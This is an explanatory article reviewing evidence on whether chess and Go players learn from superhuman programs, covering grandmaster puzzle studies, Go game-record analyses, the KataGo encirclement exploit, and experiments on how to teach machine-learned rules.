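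Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Three of the players worked on three concepts and one worked on four, so each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles in total. Phase 2 reused the Phase 1 positions, so a player with 36 puzzles saw 24 different positions.

Every player got different concepts, because the researchers could not tell in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try many. Only one person attempted each of the 13 concepts, so a failure could be due to the concept or to the player.

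The players were not told which concept a position belonged to, and they got no explanation in words. Schut and colleagues wanted the simplest form of teaching, one that could not fail because of a badly written explanation. They compare it to the way coaches set puzzles on a theme, but their version is harder because the players had to work out for themselves what a handful of positions had in common.

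The players had a fixed amount of time to take in the concepts, and at each stage they summarised their thinking in their own words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. The Lichess post names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already published research on AlphaZero with three of the study's authors, so he probably knew the program's style before Phase 1. The paper reports the scores anonymously, so outsiders can't tell which are his.

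### The scores

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The counts for each player come from the paper. The bottom row and last column are calculated here from those counts. For grandmaster 4, the paper reports a gain of 6 points, which fits 7/16 but not 7/15, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

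World-class players agreed with AlphaZero on only a quarter of the Phase 1 puzzles. The researchers had picked positions in which even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose a different move, which makes the low agreement less surprising. After the teaching, agreement rose to nearly half. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and went down on 2.

Grandmaster 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. That player started from zero and so could not get worse. The other grandmasters' combined score rose from 33 to 49 per cent.

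### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3. The paper prints two of the Phase 1 puzzles. In one, the grandmaster, playing White, chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, Black drives the bishop away with the pawn move h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

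That pawn decides the outcome of a line a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, a Black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes it. On move 12, Black's other knight moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4, Black's bishop captures the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the values beginners learn, White has given up 9 points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7. Schut and colleagues say White still stands better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn still on h7, White would be losing.

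The researchers acknowledge that players already know about provoking a weakness. They think the new part may be combining it with a queen sacrifice that brings an advantage only in the long run.

In the other puzzle, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2. Five moves later, it sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, directly in front of its own king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called Qd2 "a useful move" because it stops a black knight from reaching e4 and protects f4. But the grandmaster called the plan to push the b-pawn "not natural".

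Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept linking the two puzzles involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, but they admit that the exact link is unclear. We therefore can't tell what idea the player carried over to the new positions. The score is also weak evidence of learning, because someone with a 25 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two out of four about a quarter of the time.

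*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives reasons to doubt that the players learned much. It argues that strong players often know a concept and see it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line, so the failures on 9.Bg5 might come from weaker calculation. The post also gives a more ordinary reason for playing 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position. That advance is weaker with the pawn on h6.

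This explanation fits the low scores in Phase 1 well, but the improvement less well. The grandmasters' calculation surely did not get much better during the study, so if they solved more puzzles, they were probably looking at better candidate moves. They might have learned to do that from the concepts, or just noticed that the obvious move was usually wrong.

### A concept that a player did not learn

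The preprint by Schut and colleagues also discusses a concept that did not transfer. One of its puzzles is the drawn endgame in which the grandmaster called AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 wrong in practical terms. The answer to another is the pawn move 18.a4.

The grandmaster seems to have fully understood g4 but rejected it as a bad choice against a human opponent. Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero counts this the same as not understanding the move. A player's score on a concept can therefore fail to improve either because the concept is too hard or because the player thinks it is poor advice.

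Players were more complimentary elsewhere, calling ideas "clever" and "something new". One called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot" even after seeing AlphaZero's solution, so players who admire an idea may still not find the next example of it.

### Could the improvement be chance?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a *standard error* of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the study with other concepts of the same kind. The gain divided by its standard error is called *t*. With 13 concepts, a t above about 2.2 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The published figures give a t of about 7, which would be very strong evidence of a gain.

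The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85. The standard error looks too small. The paper's main text doesn't show how the researchers obtained it, but the published counts are enough to work out a minimum for it.

The gain on each concept is a whole number of puzzles. Eight gains are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and together they add up to 11. The least scattered numbers that fit are five gains of 2, three of 1, three of 0 and two of −1. Their squares add up to 25, so the standard deviation is

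√[(25 − 11²/13) / 12] ≈ 1.14,

and the standard error is 1.14/√13, or about 0.32. Any other set of whole numbers that fits would give a larger one. The value of t is therefore at most about 2.7. The result is still significant by this test, but the odds of a gain this large arising by chance are about 1 in 50 at best. One possibility is that 0.12 is the square of the standard error. That would make the standard error about 0.35 and t about 2.4, but this is only a guess.

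Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the 13 concepts as independent although each player was tested on three or four of them. Using one gain per player, t is 3.3 if grandmaster 4 scored 7/15 and 3.0 if the score was 7/16. The threshold for significance with four players is about 3.2, so the result is significant only if the score was 7/15, which is uncertain because of a probable misprint. A cruder test uses only the direction of change. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time.

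Individual scores are noisier still. If a player learned nothing and had a 36 per cent chance of solving each puzzle (the average over both phases), their scores on two sets of 12 puzzles would typically differ by more than two. Individual gains of 1, 2 and 3 could therefore easily be chance, and only grandmaster 1's gain of 5 stands out. The four players probably did improve as a group, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

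### If the improvement is real, what caused it?

The study had no control group, so there is no way to separate the effect of learning the concepts from any other benefit of the sessions. Between the two tests, the players studied a dozen or more positions with a superhuman program's analysis and became used to the format. Either could have helped them in Phase 3 even if the positions had shared no concept.

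The tests on neural networks did have a control group, and part of the students' improvement from the prototypes was general. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have been too.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves of any kind. They argue that elite players are harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas, but say the size of the effect is unclear.

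The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a player who isn't suggestible can benefit from knowing what kind of puzzle is coming. By the end of Phase 2, the grandmasters had seen a dozen or more solutions, many of them moves they had rejected. A sensible player would conclude that the natural move is probably wrong in the next set too. That assumption helps with puzzles chosen because two strong programs disagree about them, but it could hurt in a real game, where the natural move is usually fine.

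The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The researchers split them randomly between phases, so they did not favour Phase 3, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one player could easily have got an easier set in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as another influence on performance. If players overthought the later puzzles, their scores would understate what they had learned.

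Matching AlphaZero's moves also doesn't necessarily mean playing better. In some positions, several moves are about equally good. In others, AlphaZero's choice is best only for someone who can follow it up. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because a player must find a precise sequence of best moves to realise them. For example, a player who follows the line after 9.Bg5 as far as Black's knight jump but misses 13.hxg4 has missed the idea that makes it work, yet the scoring rule gives full credit for 9.Bg5 alone.

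Nobody tested the players again weeks later or measured whether their results in games improved, so the study only supports a claim about their performance on new puzzles shortly after a lesson. Schut and colleagues say a larger study is needed before anyone draws statistical conclusions. Their caution fits the evidence better than the standard error they report.

### Follow-up studies

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with grandmasters, though related studies have examined parts of the question. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how a machine's discoveries spread among people. Its preregistration and published data and code would help in a repeat of the chess study.

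*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* checks whether the ideas used to explain a move still separate good positions from bad ones in continuations that weren't used to find those ideas. This check could filter out poor lessons before grandmasters study them, but it doesn't test whether players can learn the ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that Schut's study used only standard chess positions. The network it examines has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. Repeating Schut's study with Chess960 puzzles added would show whether players had learned ideas they could apply outside familiar arrangements.

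### A better trial

A controlled repeat could randomly assign players to two groups. One would study prototypes of a few concepts, and the other would spend the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the same kind of solutions. Both groups would then solve the same new puzzles on the concepts. The random positions should have answers as surprising as those of the prototypes, or priming would still favour the concept group. This design is close to the comparison that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

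The number of puzzles needed depends on the difference the trial has to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual significance level, a standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where n is the number of answers per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of puzzles that the two groups solve. With the pooled scores from the original study, 25 and 47 per cent, n is about 70.

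That figure assumes that the comparison group stays at 25 per cent. If studying random positions raises that group to 36 per cent, half the original improvement, n rises to about 310. Answers from the same player also tend to be similar, so each additional one adds less information. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of puzzles per player and ρ measures the similarity. With 12 puzzles each and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the trial would need about 10 players per group if the comparison group stays at 25 per cent, and about 40 if it rises to 36 per cent.

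There aren't eighty players as strong as the original four. Ordinary grandmasters and strong masters could take part instead, but Schut and colleagues suspect that learning the concepts requires expertise at the frontier of human knowledge and that other players may need a different kind of teaching.

A more efficient design would compare each player's improvement on the concepts they studied with their improvement on concepts they didn't. Half the players would study concepts A and B, the other half would study C and D, and everyone would take tests on all four before and after. General practice and priming should help with all four concepts, while learning one concept should help mostly with that one. If half the players took the first set of puzzles before the lesson and the second after it, and the rest took them in the opposite order, differences in difficulty would largely cancel out.

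The tests should also include positions in which the natural move is best. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do worse on those. Researchers could score each move by how much it weakens the player's position according to several engines, instead of only by whether it matches AlphaZero's. Players could also continue each puzzle for several moves against an engine, which would show whether they had found the plan as well as its first move. A second test a month or two later would show whether the improvement lasts.

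Schut and colleagues also suggest changing the lessons, by letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Someone who preferred 9.Be3 could then find out what goes wrong with it. Outside researchers would need an open engine such as Leela for this and for the random positions. They could still use the original puzzles, because Schut and colleagues published all of them, though not the players' individual answers.

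## Have human players improved since programs surpassed them?

Players of backgammon, chess and Go have studied strong programs for decades, and their game records show how their play has changed. These records cover thousands of players, whereas only four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. A trial with eighty grandmasters is unlikely. But most players got access to the programs at about the same time, so few could serve as a comparison group for the game records.

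Backgammon players were probably the first experts to learn from a self-taught program. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned through self-play and came close to the level of the best human players. In backgammon, players roll dice to race their pieces around the board, and a lone piece hit by the opponent goes back to the start. When the opening roll was a 4 and a 1, many experts used the 1 to put a lone piece on an important point near home, hoping to protect it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate the two pieces at the far end of the board. Further analysis supported this move, and the best players switched to it.

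The experts had clearly adopted a novel AI strategy, but a player can benefit from this one just by memorizing it. There are only 15 possible opening rolls, so about one game in 15 starts with a 4-1. Players who memorize a program's plays also copy its errors. TD-Gammon favored the new play over the old one for a 2-1 as well, but stronger programs have since rated the two about equal, so players who copied it there gained little.

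### Seventy-one years of professional Go

Go games soon reach positions that haven't been played before, so memory should matter less. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because an earlier study by three researchers, two of whom also worked on this one, had found that most learning from AI occurred in those moves.

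They scored each move with the Go program KataGo, which chose its own move in the same position and estimated each player's chances after its choice and after the human one. It simulated 10,000 continuations per decision, or 58 billion in all. The score is

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move wins 55 per cent of the time and the player's wins 52 per cent, the player scores 97.

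Decision quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and superhuman programs became available to the public. The estimates account for differences between players, so the rise does not just reflect stronger people entering the profession.

The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Their novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50. After 2016–2017 these departures came earlier, even though they should come later as the database grows and contains more sequences.

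The table shows the quality of both kinds of move, in percentage points relative to familiar moves before superhuman AI. The figures combine the study's published estimates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who improved by 0.60 percentage points per move would save about 18 percentage points over those moves against an opponent who hadn't improved. In practice, the opponents were improving too.

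In the published estimates, new moves improved more than familiar ones, but they started lower and remain about 0.09 points worse. The estimates do not support the claim in Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that new moves now contribute more to decision quality than familiar ones.

Novelty also explains less of the improvement than the study's title suggests. Each game has only one first new move, or about one move in 60, so the extra improvement of 0.515 points on those moves raises the overall average by less than 0.01 points, out of a total rise of about 0.61. New moves could still matter indirectly by leading to positions that players handle better, but the study did not measure that.

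### Published games or visible analysis?

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million professional Go moves and found that play improved after the release of open analysis tools in October 2017, not after the publication of AlphaGo's games. Players had been able to study AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol since March 2016, which suggests that watching a superhuman program was not enough to improve their own play. The same researchers also published a peer-reviewed conference paper on the subject, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

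A published game shows only the move played in each position, not the alternatives the program rejected. An analysis tool typically shows three to five candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the predicted next five to ten moves. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned once they could observe the program's reasoning.

However, the tools also let players enter their own games, try moves the program had rejected and see how it would reply, as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo's published games were a small, fixed collection. The improvement could therefore come from seeing the analysis, getting feedback on one's own mistakes or practising more. Shin, Kim and Kim's comparison with players in military service does not separate these explanations either, because conscripts miss ordinary training as well as AI.

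Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo before Lee did, is an exception because he improved before the public tools existed. According to Scientific American, he said the matches made him see the game completely differently, and his world ranking rose sharply. He had played against the program himself, so he wasn't limited to learning from a few published games.

A second team, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), dates the change to February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than the best professionals. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they used Leela's successor, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average professional move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards,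 this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent.

The two dates are compatible because the improvement was gradual. The estimates by Choi and colleagues imply a gain over the earlier trend of only about 0.15 points in the first quarter after Leela's release, rising to 1.3 points by the end of 2019. This is consistent with players taking time to adopt the tools and learn from them.

The researchers also looked for an improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than top professionals, and found none. So extra practice against a computer, whatever its strength, probably doesn't explain the later gains.

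### Memorised corners

Better opening moves could simply be moves that players memorised from a program. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked beyond move 20, when 99 per cent of games have already left all earlier sequences behind. Quality still rose from move 21 to move 50.
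- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred sequence. Those improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from KataGo's games against itself to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that sequences copied from them would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

They conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, interprets the same data as evidence that AI has had minimal impact on human performance.

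According to the critic, the tests treat Go too much like chess, where the whole board matters to almost every move. Go players memorise corner sequences (joseki), and early in the game the corners barely affect one another. The critic cites a practice game in which the whole-board position was new from move 7, but both players were still playing memorised local sequences up to move 36.

A board can be new even when every part of it is familiar. If a player knows ten sequences for each corner, the four corners allow 10,000 combinations, before counting the different orders in which the players could reach them. The 600,000 moves from KataGo make up only about 10,000 games of 60 moves, too few to include most of the combinations that players might produce from memorised parts.

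The other tests have the same weakness. The critic points out that early positions often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that experts know many of them, not just KataGo's top-ranked move. A player can therefore choose a different move from KataGo's and still be following a memorised sequence, and so can the opponent who replies.

This is a strong objection to the tests, but it doesn't show that players learned nothing. Players still have to choose which corner sequence suits the rest of the board, and learning to choose better would be a modest form of transfer. The critic estimates from personal experience that a player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, though strong professionals might count more. To separate memory from judgement, researchers would have to examine decisions where the pattern in that part of the board was new.

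### What happened after the opening?

The best evidence for the critic's view comes from *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, which found improvement in moves 1 to 50 but none in moves 51 to 140. A game that ends in scoring lasts around 240 moves, and if players had learned general ideas from AI, they should also play better later on, when memorised sequences have run out.

Choi and colleagues report a similar decline. After Leela's release, younger players improved more than older ones, and the difference was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves. Over the first 180 moves it was 0.050. Since the second figure includes the first 30 moves, the average difference over moves 31 to 180 must be roughly

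(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02,

which is about a tenth of the difference in the opening. The calculation is approximate, because some games end before move 180, and it compares two age groups that both had access to AI. Even so, it gives little sign of a large improvement later in the game.

The study also found 33.7 per cent fewer errors, defined as moves that lower the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. The biggest mistake per game became 21.9 per cent smaller. These results would count against the critic if they covered whole games, but the study's 749,190 moves come to exactly 30 per game, so the results may describe only the opening.

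The measure might hide some improvement in the middle of the game. On an empty board, the critic's program estimates White's chance of winning at 60 per cent with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and at 44 per cent with 6.5. When a game is close, a one-point difference in score can therefore change the win rate by 16 percentage points. Once one side is almost certain to win, a much larger mistake hardly changes the win rate, so avoiding it earns almost no credit.

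Better openings could also make later play look worse. If both players reach move 60 without a serious error, the game is more likely to be close, and each later mistake lowers a player's chance of winning by more. Players could therefore have improved somewhat after the opening even if their scores for that part of the game stayed constant. Researchers could check this by measuring the points lost per move as well as the loss in winning chances.

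The positions themselves may have become harder. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the outcome in one area of the board depends on what happens in others. They used KataGo to estimate who would own each point, placed an extra stone at random and recorded how the estimates changed. They repeated this many times and linked groups of stones and contested areas whose estimates tended to change together, with stronger links between close neighbours.

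They define *tension* as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which is larger when many parts of the board are strongly connected. If five groups all affect one another with strength w, the tension is 4w, but if the groups are linked only in separate pairs, it is w. A player in a high-tension position has to consider several unfinished fights at once.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, so improvement alone doesn't explain the rise among professionals. If today's professionals play more complicated positions without making more mistakes, they have learned something that an unchanged decision-quality score wouldn't show.

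However, AI is not the only possible cause, because the rise in the complexity of professional play began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part of the rise with programs such as Crazy Stone. This is hard to believe because even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone was much weaker than professionals and had no visible effect on the quality of their moves. Complexity was probably already rising for other reasons, and superhuman programs may then have accelerated the rise.

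The records therefore show that players definitely improved in the opening, though much of this improvement could have come from memorising better corner sequences. They show no clear improvement later in the game, but they don't rule one out.

### Which players gained most?

Comparing players who had different access to AI, or used it differently, gives better evidence of cause than comparing one year with the next. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so they compared players by age, expecting those under 27 to take up the tools more readily. Younger and older players followed similar trends before Leela's release. Afterwards, the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move in the opening and matched the program's first choice more often.

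Similarly, players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo never played a match and interest in it was lower. Some older players and some Japanese players also trained with AI, so the comparisons by age and country probably understate its effect.

Younger players also won more of their games against older opponents, rising from 53.1 per cent in 2015–2016 to 58.5 per cent in 2017–2019. This is equivalent to their rating lead growing from about 22 Elo points to 60. With controls for other factors, the increase attributed to the period after Leela's release was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it. The rest might reflect better play later in the game or the effects of ageing, since many of the younger players were still approaching their peak while the older ones were past theirs.

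Players at every level improved. The weakest professionals reduced their losses in the opening by up to 49.3 per cent, and the top tenth by up to 44.8 per cent. The gap between them narrowed, but even the best players had something to learn from a stronger program.

Chess computers had a different effect, improving results only for players weaker than the machines. This finding comes from a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Choi and colleagues summarise. Players in Western Europe could get chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had to wait until about 1989. Access therefore depended more on location than on talent or enthusiasm, which makes this a better natural experiment than most.

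The early computers seem to have helped mainly as practice partners for people who lacked good human ones. They were not yet stronger than the best players, and they showed only a single move, without alternatives. The study is therefore better evidence that practising against a machine helps than that people can learn novel strategies from one. The Soviet comparison is also weakened because much else changed for Soviet players around 1989.

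Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta came closer to this question by studying how elite chess players adopted AlphaZero's ideas. Commentators often associate the program with pushing the pawn in front of a rook far up the board to restrict the opposing king. A rise in such pawn moves after DeepMind published AlphaZero's games would show that players had noticed the idea, but not that they knew when to use it. The open program Leela Chess Zero appeared in 2018, soon after the first AlphaZero games came out. Players could then analyse their own positions with a similar program, so the published games may not be the only cause of any change in their play.

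### Has play become more uniform?

People who study the same program may come to play alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, looked for this in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and counted only the first corner where the players fought, because later fights depend on stones already on the board.

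For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played. After Leela's release, their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before, soon accounted for 18.7 per cent.

The researchers also calculated the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the patterns' squared shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common patterns to 20. By this measure, the variety of players' corner patterns fell by nine tenths.

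This fits with Shin and colleagues' finding that players departed from known games earlier. Players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns into many new whole-board positions. Even twenty patterns in each of the four corners would allow 160,000 combinations, more than the roughly 98,000 games in Shin and colleagues' data.

The best players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the top tenth of players' choices, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players understand the program's suggestions better because they already know more. That is plausible, but top players also have more reason to memorise the latest opening preparation, since their opponents will have done the same. In the other study by Choi and colleagues, weaker professionals improved their move quality slightly more, so top players did not improve more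 by copying the fashionable patterns more often.

Players now spend less time on these corner patterns and more on later moves. A player who has prepared the opening at home can save thinking time for positions nobody could have prepared for. Memorisation could therefore indirectly help with the rest of the game, even if the player learns nothing about how to play it.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes players and fans who still find AI-inspired openings repetitive, and reports that the top-ranked Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. Such agreement is not by itself a sign of copying, because about 40 per cent of all the opening moves in the data of Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's first choice, and many of those games were played decades before AI could have influenced anyone.

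Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, traced openings across more than four centuries of professional games. According to Cerioli and colleagues' summary, openings changed most rapidly shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Players appear to have replaced one set of conventions with another fairly quickly, and the fastest change may be over.

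If a few patterns really are the best, players would converge on them whether they understood them or merely copied them, so uniform play doesn't show whether players understand what they adopted. The difference should show when an opponent deliberately plays a rare, slightly inferior move to escape the prepared sequences. A player who understands the pattern should be able to punish the move, while one who has only memorised it may not notice that anything is wrong.

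### Learning to beat KataGo

A clearer case of transfer came from a program that exploited a weakness in the Go program KataGo. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an *adversary* by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

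The adversary's best-known method is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. KataGo seems to evaluate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. The press reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. He built the encirclement slowly while playing elsewhere on the board as a distraction.

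Even the world's best player has needed a head start to compete with KataGo. In *go lives*, Lantz discusses a match in which Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two. By the Elo formula, an amateur rated 1,000 points below a program would be expected to win about three games in a thousand. Luck or ordinary practice could not plausibly explain such an amateur winning 14 games out of 15, so that case is convincing even without a control group.

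Pelrine also could not have won by memorising moves, because KataGo's replies varied and he had to create the ring in different positions and decide when to draw the program's moves away from it. He had learned one idea well enough to use it in new games. The idea was easier to learn than most of AlphaZero's because it can be stated in one sentence and doesn't depend on superhuman calculation.

Pelrine's gain was narrow, though, because the attack exploits a blind spot that Go programs share. A competent human opponent would rescue the ring. Pelrine had also worked with the people who discovered the weakness, so he knew more than he could have learned from the game records alone. KataGo's developers later trained the program on such positions, which made the original attack less effective, but researchers then trained new adversaries that beat the improved versions too.

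## Which explanations help people learn a machine's strategy, and which do harm?

Kellin Pelrine could learn to beat KataGo partly because the attack can be explained in one sentence. Most machine strategies take longer to explain, and a teacher could present the same strategy as a rule, a flowchart, a tip, a set of corrections or a collection of examples. To find out which form works, researchers randomly assign people to different lessons, then test everyone on the same kind of new problem. These experiments are limited because the tasks are small, the learners are mostly students or paid online workers, and the "machine's strategy" is often one that people already knew.

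### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues describe their experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised their "grandparent" example as a chemistry problem by replacing the names and family words with meaningless codes. They recruited 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming.

One group of 22 saw labelled examples, tried to write down the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw the rule that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead of the first stage, then saw the rule. The table shows average scores out of seven.

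| Group | Examples only | After seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first, then the rule | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Rule only | not tested | 4.33 |

Only one student found the correct rule from the examples, and the researchers left that student out of the averages.

The rule accounts for slightly less than the first group's full rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because those students had already spent time on the problem. Comparing the two groups on their first test avoids this and gives a gap of 2.57 questions, or about 3.7 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. Including the excluded student, who got full marks, would raise the 1.76 only to 2.00.

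Some of the students' later improvement may just reflect a greater willingness to answer. Five of the seven questions seem to have been yes-or-no, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The students scored less than that from examples, presumably because many of them answered "don't know". The test may also have been too easy to show comprehensibility, which by definition requires people to apply the rule without seeing it again. In a companion experiment on family relations, the rules reappeared beside the questions. If the chemistry test used the same layout, students only had to apply a rule in front of them, which is easier than remembering one.

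That companion experiment, with 78 students, shows that a rule's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Written out in full, the rule for "great-grandparent" takes eight lines and the rule for "ancestor" takes four. Yet 54 students correctly worked out what the longer rule meant, and only 32 worked out the shorter one. The ancestor rule refers to itself, so a reader must track how many times it has been applied.

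Students who recognised the ancestor rule averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. But asking students to name a rule before they answered didn't help, so a good name may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

### An explanation that made players worse

Ai and four colleagues, including Muggleton, found that a correct explanation can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares of noughts and crosses, but the winning lines are much harder to see.

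Each online participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw the correct answers, and half also saw written and visual explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The main comparison covers 58 of the 90 participants (29 in each group) whose first scores were neither very high nor very low.

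The rules depend on *pairs*. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

| Position | Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make one pair, so that after the opponent's block you can win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

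Ordinary noughts and crosses shows why the last rule is hard to use. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. X holds corner 1, O holds square 2, and it is X's turn. If X takes the centre, square 5, X has one pair (1 and 5), and O has to block at 9. X then takes 7, which makes two pairs at once (1 and 7, 5 and 7). O has no pair and can block only one of X's, so X wins.

The opposite corner, square 9, also makes one pair. But when O blocks at 5, O gets a pair of its own, so X has to block at 8 and no longer has a forced win. A player who remembers only "make exactly one pair" can't tell the winning move from the mistake. The researchers think something like this caused the harm, with people learning only part of the rule and relying on it.

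### When a rule is too much to hold in the head

Ai et al. explain their results with a *cognitive window*, the range of rules that people can both learn and use. A rule can fall outside it because people can't learn it or because they can't use it.

The rule may be too long to learn. The researchers model learning as a search through possible rules and count how many there are. Their program builds each clause of a rule from one of four templates, which have up to three places, each filled by one of two basic notions (making a move or counting pairs). That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses, and 32ⁿ possible rules with n clauses. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimate that online workers could handle two clauses and university students four.

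| Clauses | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| 2 (online workers) | 1,024 |
| 4 (students) | about 1 million |
| 7 (the win-in-three rule) | about 34 billion |

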